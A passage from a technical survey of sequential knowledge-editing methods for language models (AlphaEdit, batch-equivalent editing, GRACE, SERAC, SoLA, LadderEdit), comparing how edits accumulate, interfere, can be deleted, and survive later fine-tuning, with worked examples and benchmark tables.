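where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the change.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that W is (1, 0) and the next edit has the key (0.6, 0.8) and a gap of −1.6. If the sampled keys all point along (1, 0), P keeps only the second component of each key. The editor must then close the gap using only the 0.8, so if we ignore the size penalty, it adds (0, −2) to W. W becomes (1, −2), and the output for (1, 0) is still 1.

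This guarantee holds only approximately, and only for the sampled keys. In a real model, every direction is used at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, is below 0.01. The projection also constrains only the editor's updates, so later fine-tuning can still change what it protects.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit had a success score of 98.9 percent, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's locality score was 67.9 percent, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT and 89.5 before any edits, so it reduced the damage to neighbouring subjects but did not prevent it.

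Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, success was between 48 and 50 percent on all four models, no better than guessing. After 10,000, it was 69.4 percent on Llama 3 and 97.8 percent on GPT-J. This recovery is hard to explain because AlphaEdit never repeats an old edit. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it reflects a fault in the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, within 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the feed-forward part before passing it on, which may distort the value the edit added.

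### The running sums A and B

Batch-equivalent editing, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, gives the weights that a single batch of all edits so far would give. It needs two running sums:

Aⱼ = λC + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kⱼkⱼᵀ

Bⱼ = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rⱼkⱼᵀ, with rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ

For each new edit, the editor computes the key and the gap in the original model, adds kkᵀ to A and rkᵀ to B, and sets

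Wⱼ = W₀ + BⱼAⱼ⁻¹

In the example with two overlapping keys, W₀ is (0, 0) and the gaps are 1 and −1. Without the penalty, A has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and B is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). Multiplying B by the inverse of A gives (1, −2), the matrix that satisfies both edits. The order of the edits does not matter because A and B are sums over the edits.

The update in the table reaches the same result step by step. The term (Wⱼ₋₁ − W₀)kⱼ is what earlier edits contribute to the output for the new key, and the editor subtracts it before correcting the rest.

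Batch-equivalent editing is closer to AlphaEdit than the three groups suggest. Fang and colleagues measure the gap at the current weights, so it already accounts for earlier edits. With that definition, the history-regularised and batch-equivalent updates have the same formula. They differ only in where the keys and target values come from, since Liu and colleagues take them from the original model and a sequential editor normally takes them from the model as edited so far. But Liu and colleagues describe history-regularised editing as their own update without the subtracted term, so their experiments don't show how much of the history-regularised method's weakness comes from the missing term and how much from choosing targets in an already edited model.

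The two running sums also have a close precedent in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared ten months earlier. That paper solves nearly the same problem with a standard technique called recursive least squares, adding a penalty on the distance from the original weights. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, the method's success rate was 89.9 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for AlphaEdit. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the two methods were almost equal, at 94.5 and 94.1 percent.

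Wang and colleagues also retested the oldest edits to Llama 3 after the whole series had been applied. The success rate was 71.2 percent for the first 500 edits and 81.3 percent for the first 4,000, compared with 89.9 percent for the whole series. This fits the prediction from Hu and colleagues' formula that the oldest edits degrade most. In an exact batch solution, an edit's age would make no difference. Age probably matters here because edits in other layers change the keys, so the keys stored for old edits no longer match those the model now produces.

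### When protection gets in the way

Protecting earlier edits is a disadvantage when a new edit should replace an old one. Suppose the Starmer edit has an E of 9, so that it closes 90 percent of the gap between the layer's current output and the edit's target. The Streeting edit has the same key, which is now part of the penalty, so its E falls to 0.9 and it closes only 47 percent of its gap. The Burnham edit closes 32 percent. The layer then returns a mixture in which the three targets have equal weight, although only Burnham is correct.

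Whether the model then answers "Burnham" depends on the later layers. The arithmetic is the same for history-regularised and batch-equivalent updates, as long as the gap is measured relative to the current weights. To avoid the mixture, the operator has to subtract the outdated edits' terms from A and B before adding the new edit's terms.

### Proved limits on weight growth

Liu and colleagues proved limits on how far the norm of the edited matrix can rise above its original value. In these limits, c is the greatest length of any key, g is the greatest length of any gap, and m is the smallest eigenvalue of λC. The constant α measures how well the keys cover all directions. The last column shows the three updates applied to a layer with a single weight that starts at 0, where λC, every key and every gap equal 1.

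| Group | Greatest possible growth after t edits | Single weight after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | g t / (2√m) | 5,000 |
| History-regularised | (g c / α)(1 + log t) | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | g c / α | 1.0 |

The history-agnostic editor adds ½ with every edit. The history-regularised editor adds ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, because the penalty grows with each edit. The batch-equivalent editor ends at 10,000/10,001. For the first two editors, a gap of 1 means that each edit's target is 1 above the current output, whereas for the batch-equivalent editor it means that every edit's target is 1.

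One of the two assumptions behind the proofs is that keys and gaps never exceed a fixed length. This is doubtful for editors that measure the gap at the current weights, since a deteriorating model can produce ever larger gaps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and use it to explain why weights can explode shortly before a collapse. Their own editor largely avoids the problem by taking keys and gaps from the original model, which never changes.

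The other assumption is that the keys span every direction. Llama 3's keys have 14,336 dimensions, so 10,000 edits alone cannot span them all. The penalty λC still limits the growth, but without this assumption a similar argument gives an upper bound that rises with the square root of the number of edits.

In practice, the norm rose slowly under batch-equivalent editing. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose from 170 to 212 in the first edited layer, with the increases getting smaller, and by 8 to 23 in the other four. With the history-regularised version of MEMIT, it rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as the edits began to fail and the model became worse at judging film reviews.

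Filters that only shrink a finished change, as REVIVE does, are still limited by norm growth in the editor they are added to. When Liu and colleagues added four such filters to a history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit, the filters delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. They applied one edit at a time, whereas the tests of REVIVE used batches of 100. An editor can also restrict the norm directly. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) adds a norm penalty to the least-squares problem, along with early stopping, and reports 10,000 sequential edits without a loss of general ability.

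### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

The longest test of batch-equivalent editing applied 10,000 edits to Qwen3 one by one, using MEMIT's form of the penalty. The results, in percent, include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Dataset and edits | Success | Generality | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact, 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
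| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE, 5,000 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 74.5 |
| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

The success rate is impressive, especially because an edit counted as a success only if the new object was the model's most probable answer, which is a stricter test than CounterFact's usual one. General ability also held up. Every MMLU score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, so the two-point drop after the CounterFact edits would be about four questions. Generality was poor from the start, as the edits worked on only about half of CounterFact's paraphrases.

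The locality score of 8.8 percent reflects how locality was measured more than it reflects damage to the model. Liu and colleagues count an unrelated prompt as preserved only if the model's most probable answer is the "original" one. If this meant the base model's own answer, an untouched model would score 100 percent, but two editors that store edits outside the weights scored only 21.6 percent on Llama 3. The "original" answer must therefore be the one recorded in CounterFact, which even an unedited model seldom ranks first. The usual locality score, such as the 67.9 percent for AlphaEdit, only requires the recorded answer to be more probable than the edit's new object, so the two scores are not comparable.

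On Llama 3, a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8 percent after 10,000 edits, close to the achievable 21.6 percent. Qwen3 has no such reference score, and the effect of the first 1,000 edits is unknown. Its score later fell from 11.3 to 8.8 percent, a loss of about a fifth of the remaining correct answers, though part of this drop may come from testing more records at each stage. Ordinary batch editing also scored 8.8 percent, so making the edits one at a time did not cause the loss.

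One reason even the exact batch solution declines is that the errors on new facts add up with every edit, while the penalty for disturbing old knowledge keeps a fixed weight. Wang and colleagues show that the penalty's share of the total shrinks in proportion to the number of edits unless the operator raises its weight as edits accumulate.

### Where exact equivalence fails

Rounding errors can build up over thousands of updates. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the same solution on Qwen3. Recomputing the weights from W₀, A and B after each edit gave the same scores as batch editing, with a success rate of 91.3 percent after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Updating the previous weights but computing the inverse of A from scratch gave 88.2 percent, and updating both the weights and the inverse gave 81.2 percent.

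The reported speed comes from this last calculation, which took about 9 hours for 10,000 single edits to Llama 3, compared with 18 for AlphaEdit. An operator therefore can't get both that speed and the exact result.

A more basic limit is that the proof requires keys and gaps to stay fixed. This holds for one layer, or for several layers that the editor treats independently, as in the 10,000-edit experiment. It doesn't hold for MEMIT's full procedure, where each layer's update depends on the updates below it. MEMIT first finds the output that the last edited layer should produce. It then works upwards from the lowest layer, each time closing part of the remaining gap and recomputing the keys for the next layer. Each later edit shifts those keys again, so the sums stored for the higher layers go out of date.

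Liu and colleagues tested this connected procedure with 10,000 edits to Qwen3. On CounterFact, batch editing succeeded on 92.1 percent of edits, while the sequential version succeeded on 89.7 percent with target values from the original model and 93.8 percent with target values from the current one. On ZsRE, the corresponding scores were 91.3, 88.8 and 98.3 percent. Giving up exact equivalence can improve the edits, but the operator can then no longer use A and B to work out exactly what the model would be without a given edit.

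### Running statistics instead of earlier keys

UltraEdit has no penalty for earlier keys, yet it retains far longer series of edits than other editors that lack this penalty. In *ULTRAEDIT*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed it to work without identifying a subject or searching for a target value. For each edit, the editor runs the model on the question and the correct answer and records two vectors at the layer it will change: the layer's input h at the answer's position, and the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the layer's output so that the answer becomes more probable.

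Next, the editor normalises both vectors. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of all such vectors so far, including those from earlier edits. It scales the normalised gradients to obtain the desired output changes, stacks these in a matrix V and the inputs in a matrix H, and solves

Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

UltraEdit takes earlier edits into account only through a running mean and standard deviation. Gu and colleagues report that it makes up to a million edits with high accuracy, at more than seven times the speed of the fastest earlier method. In their comparison on ZsRE with Llama 3, UltraEdit succeeded on 90.1 percent of edits and AlphaEdit on 74.3 percent.

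*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) investigates why such a small summary of past edits is enough. Removing the normalisation made performance collapse immediately, which is direct evidence that stability depends on it. Early edits could also help later ones succeed, rather than interfering with them as edits ordinarily do. The paper proposes that statistics from past edits calibrate future updates, which keeps the model stable and the statistics reliable.

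The paper also proves that normalisation combined with a size penalty like UltraEdit's makes the updates approach right angles to one another and keeps their norms bounded. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total change then grows with the square root of the number of updates. This is slower than the linear limit for history-agnostic editors but faster than the logarithmic limit. An improved editor, StableEdit, starts with a warm-up stage and removes correlations between the components of the vectors.

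### Learned editors and rotations

RLEdit trains an editor network, as MEND does, but uses reinforcement learning with a reward that takes earlier edits into account. Reports conflict on how well it holds up over many edits. Gu and colleagues measured a success rate of 91.3 percent on ZsRE with Llama 3, slightly higher than UltraEdit's, and *More Edits, More Stable* finds that RLEdit largely preserves general abilities. But in Liu and colleagues' test, it scored 93.8 percent on ZsRE after 300 edits and zero after 6,000.

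Liu and colleagues applied one edit at a time, which they consider the hardest setting, and they point out that RLEdit accounts for earlier edits only during its training. After training, the editor network stays fixed while the model it edits keeps changing. Batch size affects other methods too. In their work on geometry-aware regularization, Liu and colleagues tested 10,000 edits in batches of 1, 20 and 200, and every existing method they compared collapsed or deteriorated severely in at least one setting.

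*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) presents MOSE, another method that avoids weight growth. MOSE multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the weight matrix's norm and singular values stay the same however many edits follow. In 500 steps of ten edits each on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, MOSE continued to perform well while earlier methods deteriorated. However, a constant norm does not fully protect the model, because rotations can still turn the strong directions away from their original positions, as happened before the collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with MEMIT.

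### Combining edits and storing the past

The sums A and B also let several parties edit one model. Suppose two departments each have a copy of the same base model and their own list of edits. Each department sums kkᵀ and rkᵀ over its edits and sends the two totals to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the totals from both departments with a single λC and solves for the weights, getting the same weights as if one editor had processed both lists in a batch.

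Adding the departments' finished weight changes would not work as well. If both had made the same edit with an E of 9, adding them would move the output 180 percent of the way to its target, whereas the combined sums would move it 95 percent. Neither approach resolves a disagreement between departments that want different values for the same key. Least squares returns a mixture of the two values.

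The methods differ greatly in how much they store about earlier edits. The sizes below are for one edited layer of Llama 3 at ordinary 32-bit precision:

| Method | Information kept about earlier edits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT as first published | none | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | sum of kkᵀ | 0.8 GB |
| Batch-equivalent editing | A, B and the original weights | 1.2 GB |
| Wang and colleagues' editor | inverse of a sum like A | 0.8 GB |
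| UltraEdit | count, mean and standard deviation | 0.15 MB |

These sizes all stay constant however many edits are made, because each method merges its edits into running totals. The operator therefore can't identify an individual edit from the totals, and would need a separate record of the Streeting edit's key and gap to subtract it from A and B.

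## Edits stored beside the weights, and how one is deleted

An external editor keeps edits as entries in a store, so the operator can look up the Streeting edit and delete it. The software checks every query against the store:

1. It runs the model on the query up to a chosen layer and takes the vector there as the query's key.
2. It measures the distance from this key to every stored key.
3. If the nearest stored key is closer than a threshold, it applies the edit that belongs to that key.
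4. Otherwise, the base model answers as if nobody had ever edited it.

The key usually comes from the last token of the whole query, whereas ROME uses the last token of the subject's name. Questions about the United Kingdom's prime minister and its currency therefore have different keys.

The base weights stay fixed, so a new edit can't damage what the model learned in training. Edits can still interfere with each other in routing, when the software chooses which edit, if any, applies to a query. The software can apply the wrong edit or miss the right one, and either error can depend on what else is in the store.

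### A codebook with adjustable radii

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a table, or codebook, to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. When a query falls within a key's radius, the entry's value replaces the layer's output at the last token of the prompt, and the later layers continue from there. The researchers find a value that produces the right answer by starting with a random vector and running 100 steps of gradient descent. If the layer's inputs and outputs have 4,096 numbers each, an entry takes about 33 kilobytes at 32-bit precision.

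What GRACE does with a new edit depends on the nearest existing key:

| Nearest key | Change to the codebook |
|---|---|
| Far away | Add an entry with a standard starting radius |
| Close, with the same answer | Add no entry, but enlarge the existing radius |
| Close, with a different answer | Add an entry and set both radii to half the distance between the keys |

Setting both radii to half the distance between two keys can undo an earlier edit. Suppose the keys lie on a line and the starting radius is 1. The first edit has its key at 0 and the answer "French". The second edit's question lies at 1.5 and has the same answer, so GRACE enlarges the first radius to 2 and adds no key. The third edit's question lies at 1.6 and has the answer "German", so GRACE adds a key there and sets both radii to 0.8. The second question is now outside the first radius and only 0.1 from the new key, so the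 model answers "German".

In the prime minister's case, the Starmer and Streeting edits answer the same question, so the distance between their keys is zero. Under the published rule, both radii shrink to zero and neither edit applies any more. The operator would have to delete the Starmer entry before adding the Streeting entry.

Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 ZsRE edits to T5, a model with 60 million weights. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.31 to 0.96 on the edited questions. On unrelated questions it fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Because the edits left the weights unchanged, this drop must come from unrelated questions that fell within the radius of some edit.

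GRACE preserved GPT-2 XL's performance on ordinary text even better. After 1,392 edits that replaced false sentences in biographies, perplexity on ordinary web text was 15.8, compared with 16.0 before editing and 30.3 after the same edits with ROME. In a test with T5, searching the codebook made the edited model 1.32 times slower than the original, but the delay did not grow as the codebook reached about 4,500 entries.

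### Too narrow or too wide

Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose the store holds the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer Burnham. The paraphrase "Who is the UK PM?" lies at a distance of 0.4 from the stored question, and "Who was the UK's prime minister in 2005?" lies at 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 misses the paraphrase. A threshold of 0.5 includes it but also makes the model answer "Burnham" to the question about 2005. No threshold handles both correctly, because the question about 2005 is closer to the stored question than the paraphrase is.

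Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this trade-off in sequences of 3,000 edits to T5. With a larger starting radius, the edits worked on more unseen paraphrases and the codebook needed fewer keys, but the model kept fewer of its original answers. Edits in the middle layers carried over to paraphrases better than edits in early or late layers. The researchers suggest that a layer is easier to edit if it places questions with the same meaning close together.

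On larger models, GRACE often misses paraphrases. In *LadderEdit*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used GRACE to make 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 and measured perfect success and locality, but only 34 percent generality. On Mistral, which has 7 billion weights, generality was 1 percent. A very narrow radius would produce this pattern.

GRACE also treats each edit in isolation, whatever the radius. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit that changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not change its answer about the second-to-last one.

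### A classifier in place of a radius

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaced the radius with a trained classifier. Its editor, SERAC, stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For every query, the classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant. If the most probable edit scores at least 0.5, a second model receives that edit and the query and writes the answer. Otherwise, the base model answers. Plain retrieval is similar, except that the base model itself receives the stored text in its prompt.

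A classifier can learn relationships that do not depend on similar wording. After the edit about Boris Johnson, for example, the answer to "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" should also change. Mitchell and colleagues tested such cases with ten edits at a time on a version of T5 with 770 million weights. The classifier recognised 98.5 percent of simple paraphrases, but only 85.5 percent of questions that required inference from the edit. It correctly rejected 96.7 percent of the questions that resembled an edit but should have kept their old answers.

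In a fact-checking task, the classifier rejected only 70.6 percent of such lookalikes. Many of these statements contain numbers, and a single vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. A slower classifier that reads the edit and the query together did better than one that computes a vector for each and compares them.

Most of SERAC's errors on the harder questions came from routing. When the second model received the right edit, it answered 98.7 percent of the inference questions correctly. But it is much smaller than the base model and has learned to rely on the edit it receives, so it could answer only 4 percent of the lookalike questions that should have gone to the base model.

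Adding edits to SERAC one by one gives the same system as adding them all at once, because each edit is a separate item in a list. The drawback is that the order of the edits has no effect on the answer. If the list contains Starmer, Streeting and Burnham as answers to the same question, nothing in SERAC's design favours the newest, so the operator has to delete the outdated entries. Mitchell and colleagues tested at most 75 edits at once, so their results provide little evidence about routing among thousands.

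### Moving clusters and shared modules

*MELO* (2023) uses low-rank adapters instead of replacement vectors. It trains each batch of edits in a separate block of adapter weights, groups the edits' keys into clusters, and records which block each cluster should activate. The blocks do not overlap, so training one leaves the others unchanged. But a cluster's centre moves as new edits join the cluster.

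Suppose a cluster's centre is the average of its members and a query matches if it lies within 1 of the centre. The first edit lies at 0, and later edits at 1, 1.4 and 1.7 join the cluster in that order. Each was within 1 of the centre when it joined, but together they move the centre from 0 to about 1.03. A query at 0 then no longer matches, although nobody has changed the first edit's adapter.

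*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* tested MELO for such errors on SCOTUS, a set of US Supreme Court documents that a model has to sort by topic. The paper varied the cluster radius to change how often the centres moved, then counted how many queries activated a different adapter from the one assigned during editing. Runs in which the centres moved more often had more wrong matches and lower accuracy on both edited and unedited documents.

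This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because changing the radius also changes the number of clusters and how far each one reaches. Freezing the centres while keeping the radius the same would isolate the effect of their movement.

In other editors, the edits share the memory itself. ELDER trains a network to score a common pool of adapters for each query, then combines the highest-scoring ones. WISE writes edits into a side memory, and a router sends each query to either that memory or the original weights. MEMOIR uses a mask to select part of its memory for each query. These designs can be very compact. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ELDER took up 0.08 GB and MEMOIR 0.14 GB after 10,000 edits, but later edits compete with earlier ones for the same space.

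The same researchers measured how the external editors held up on Llama 3 between 100 and 2,000 ZsRE edits. The scores are in percent:

| Editor | Success, 100 edits | Success, 2,000 edits | Generality, 100 edits | Generality, 2,000 edits | Locality, 100 edits | Locality, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100 | 100 | 39 | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| MELO | 81 | 55 | 76 | 49 | 96 | 89 |
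| ELDER | 78 | 49 | 72 | 44 | 93 | 86 |
| WISE | 62 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| MEMOIR | 87 | 71 | 84 | 62 | 95 | 77 |

Keeping edits outside the base weights was therefore not enough to make them last. The scores do not separate the decline caused by wrong routing from the decline caused by edits overwriting one another in shared memory.

### One frozen adapter and a fixed key

SoLA, the method in the 2026 paper that examined MELO, never updates an entry after creating it. It trains a rank-4 adapter for each edit while the base model and all other adapters stay frozen. Each example question in an edit has its own key, the vector at the question's last token, and all of the edit's keys point to the same adapter. A query activates the nearest key's adapter only if the distance to that key is below 0.01. This check happens at the first edited layer, and the other edited layers use its result.

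On ZsRE with a small T5 model, SoLA scored 0.99 on edited questions and 0.73 on unrelated ones. MELO scored 0.98 and 0.72, far better than it did on Llama 3 in Yu and colleagues' comparison. The table in the SoLA paper gives these scores under reversed headings, as the figures it repeats from Hartvigsen and colleagues show. It also lists poor scores for SERAC that belong to Defer, a variant that Hartvigsen and colleagues adapted to their own test, so those scores are not evidence against SERAC as published.

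A threshold of 0.01 should keep unrelated questions from triggering an edit, but it may be too narrow to catch paraphrases. The main results don't score paraphrases separately. In a plot of the vectors for five questions and their rephrasings, each question is grouped with its own rephrasings. This shows that paraphrases lie near one another, but not that they lie within 0.01.

It is also unclear how well SoLA leaves unrelated text alone in larger models. After edits to Llama 3 from a dataset called UniEdit, perplexity on unrelated text was 144 with SoLA, 153 with MELO, 173 with ELDER and 244 with GRACE. An external editor that never reacted to such text would leave the base model's perplexity unchanged. The four figures differ, so if all four editors started from the same model, at least three changed predictions they should have left alone. The comparison has no figure for the unedited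 model, so we can't tell which editor stayed closest to it.

### Deleting a key

To delete an edit from SoLA, an operator must remove all of its keys so that no query can reach its adapter. SoLA trains each adapter on the frozen base model without the other adapters, so the remaining entries are the same as if the deleted edit had never existed. The removal is therefore exact and doesn't require replaying the other edits.

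In the prime minister example, deleting the Streeting entry doesn't affect the museum edit, and it makes the Starmer entry apply again if the operator has kept it. The Streeting and Starmer entries have identical keys, so while both are in the store, the software needs a rule for choosing between them, such as preferring the newest.

The researchers demonstrated deletion on five ZsRE questions by removing the keys of four edits and keeping the fifth. One edit had corrected the date of the 1905 Tsetserleg earthquake from 20 February to 9 July, and after its deletion the model answered 20 February again. The model also returned to the base model's answers for the other three deleted edits, and the fifth edit still worked.

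This result follows almost directly from the design, since the output comes from the frozen base model alone when no key matches. Problems are more likely if the operator overlooks one of an edit's keys, or if a query falls within the threshold of a neighbouring key after its own key is deleted. A test of five questions can't show how often these problems would occur in a store with thousands of entries.

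Deletion is less precise when edits share a key. GRACE stored its 1,000 ZsRE edits to T5 under 137 keys, so deleting one key would withdraw 7.3 edits on average. GRACE merges edits that lie close together and have the same answer, so the edits under one key may include different questions as well as rephrasings of the same one. In the biography test, where almost every edit had a unique sentence as its answer, 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys, and the operator could have deleted most of them individually.

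Deleting a key in GRACE may not fully undo its edit, even when the key serves only that edit. In the example on the line, the third edit reduced the first key's radius from 2 to 0.8. Deleting the third key does not restore that radius, so the question at 1.5 now gets the base model's answer instead of "French". The weights are untouched, but the codebook differs from the one that would exist if the operator had never made the third edit.

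MELO has the same problem with its clusters, because a deleted edit has already moved its cluster's centre. Edits from the same batch also share a block of adapter weights, so an operator can't delete the block without losing the whole batch. Removing only the edit's key would stop matching queries from reaching the block, but the edit's influence would remain in the weights that the other edits use. ELDER's edits share a common pool of adapters, so no adapter belongs to a single edit.

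### Earlier support for rollback

Hartvigsen and colleagues pointed out that an operator can detach GRACE's codebook, inspect it and easily undo edits without affecting the model. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, dated 20 March 2026, came later and incorrectly describes its controllable rollback as the first in the literature.

Working software also existed almost two years earlier, when EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for model editing, announced rollback for GRACE on 29 March 2024. Its instructions cover the same situation as SoLA's test, withdrawing one edit from a series without losing the others, and a single command does it. OneEdit, also from 2024, used GRACE too. SoLA differs in that its entries never merge or change after they are created, which makes deletion cleaner.

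To remove an edit, EasyEdit looks it up by its label, which by default is the new answer. If one edit names Keir Starmer as prime minister and another names him as leader of the Labour Party, both would have the label "Keir Starmer", so the operator should give every edit a unique label. The developers planned to add rollback for other methods, but a later version of EasyEdit's documentation, with news up to March 2026, still lists only GRACE as supporting it.

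### The cost of keeping every edit separate

Storing a separate adapter for every edit takes a lot of space. When Yu and colleagues gave each of 10,000 edits to Llama 3 its own adapter of rank 8, the adapters took up 100.9 GB, while the model needs about 16 GB at 16-bit precision. SERAC stores each edit as a text entry of about 3 kilobytes, so 10,000 edits would need about 30 megabytes, plus space for the classifier and the second model.

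LadderEdit, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, compresses each adapter after training. It splits the adapter's weight change into parts by singular value decomposition, uses their strengths to predict how many it needs, and keeps only the strongest. It then tests the compressed edit on its own prompt, on paraphrases and on unrelated questions, adding one part at a time until the edit passes or reaches its original rank. With the prediction, LadderEdit runs an average of 1.21 tests per edit, compared with eight for trying every rank.

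A single part was enough for 81 percent of ZsRE edits and 76 percent of CounterFact edits. But too much compression can produce a plausible but wrong answer. One edit was meant to give Spartak Myjava as the footballer Stanislav Romanov's team. The model answered "Spartak Mytishchi" with one part and gave the right name with two.

Compression reduced the store for 10,000 edits by a factor of 5.2, to 19.4 GB, but increased the time to add an edit from 86 to 124 milliseconds. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, the compressed and uncompressed adapters both scored 94 percent on success, 89 percent on generality and 100 percent on locality.

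Yu and colleagues report that the saving grows with the number of edits, from about 2 times at 100 edits to about 12 times at 50,000. Keeping one part out of eight saves at most a factor of 8, so lower rank alone can't explain the 12-fold saving.

Compressing every edit also worked much better than keeping only some at full size. On CounterFact, storing about 91 of the 512 adapters in full scored 0.43 on the researchers' combined measure. LadderEdit compressed all 512 edits into the same amount of space and scored 0.86.

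In the longest test, Qwen2.5 received 50,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset based on changes to Wikidata. LadderEdit reached 75 percent success, 84 percent generality and 98 percent locality. GRACE had 99 percent success but only 28 percent generality, and MEMOIR had 66 percent success and 68 percent generality.

These scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers supplied LadderEdit with the correct edit for each question, while GRACE and MEMOIR had to select it. The test shows that compressed edits can still work at this scale, but it doesn't measure the routing errors that would occur in a real store of 50,000 edits.

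Yu and colleagues tested LadderEdit with real search systems, though only on 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3. The average of success, generality and locality fell from 95 percent with perfect lookup to between 88 and 92 percent, depending on the system. In the one system tested with both uncompressed and compressed adapters, the average fell equally for both, so the loss came from errors in finding the edits, not from compressing them.

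LadderEdit's store still grows with every edit because each edit keeps at least one part, so that any edit can be deleted separately. If the operator limits the store's total size, LadderEdit compresses existing edits further whenever the store exceeds that limit, starting with those that gain least from the extra detail. A new edit can then weaken an old one even though they share no weights.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest another way to limit the size of a store, by training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the store. But this would turn all the external edits into weight changes, so the operator could no longer withdraw one by deleting its key.

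## What later fine-tuning and compression do to edits

Operators of models in continuous use also fine-tune them, compress them and apply unlearning, and any of these steps can erase an edit that has survived thousands of later edits. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on data for a particular task and can change the weights that hold the edits. Compression stores the weights less precisely or sets some of them to zero. Unlearning is meant to remove a whole area of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons.

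### Success before and after fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) examined 254 configurations of editing and fine-tuning. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND to GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They then fine-tuned most of the models on commonsense questions and some on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, LoRA trains a low-rank adapter, and DoRA is a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

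The success rates for 1,000 ZsRE edits, in percent, show how much the outcome varies:

| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
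| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning cut the success rate of edits, relative to its value before fine-tuning, by 5 percent on GPT-J, 35 percent on GPT-2 XL and 74 percent on Llama 2, averaged over MEMIT, AlphaEdit and all three numbers of edits. LoRA and DoRA each cut it by about 30 percent across the three models. Losses usually grew with the number of edits. On GPT-J, LoRA cut MEMIT's success rate by 10 percent with 100 edits and by 31 percent with 10,000. DoRA also lowered MEND's success rate on Llama 3.1 with 1,000 edits, from 82.2 to 63.4 percent.

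How well edits survive fine-tuning also depends on the fine-tuning data. With 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, edit success was 89.9 percent after fine-tuning on commonsense questions but 75.6 percent after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, which contains many more facts.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the share of successful edits to GPT-J that failed after fine-tuning. The highest was 25.3 percent, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits from ZsRE followed by LoRA. But the success rate in the same test fell from 89.8 to 50.0 percent, so at least 44 percent of the successful edits failed if both figures use the same yes-or-no criterion. The ZsRE success rate probably gives partial credit, though, because 100 edits scored 99.07 percent, and counting each edit as a success or a failure would give a whole number. For DoRA, the paper reports that no successful edits failed even though the success rate fell by 66 points,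 which is almost certainly an error. The success rates are therefore a better guide to the damage than the 25.3 percent figure.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile

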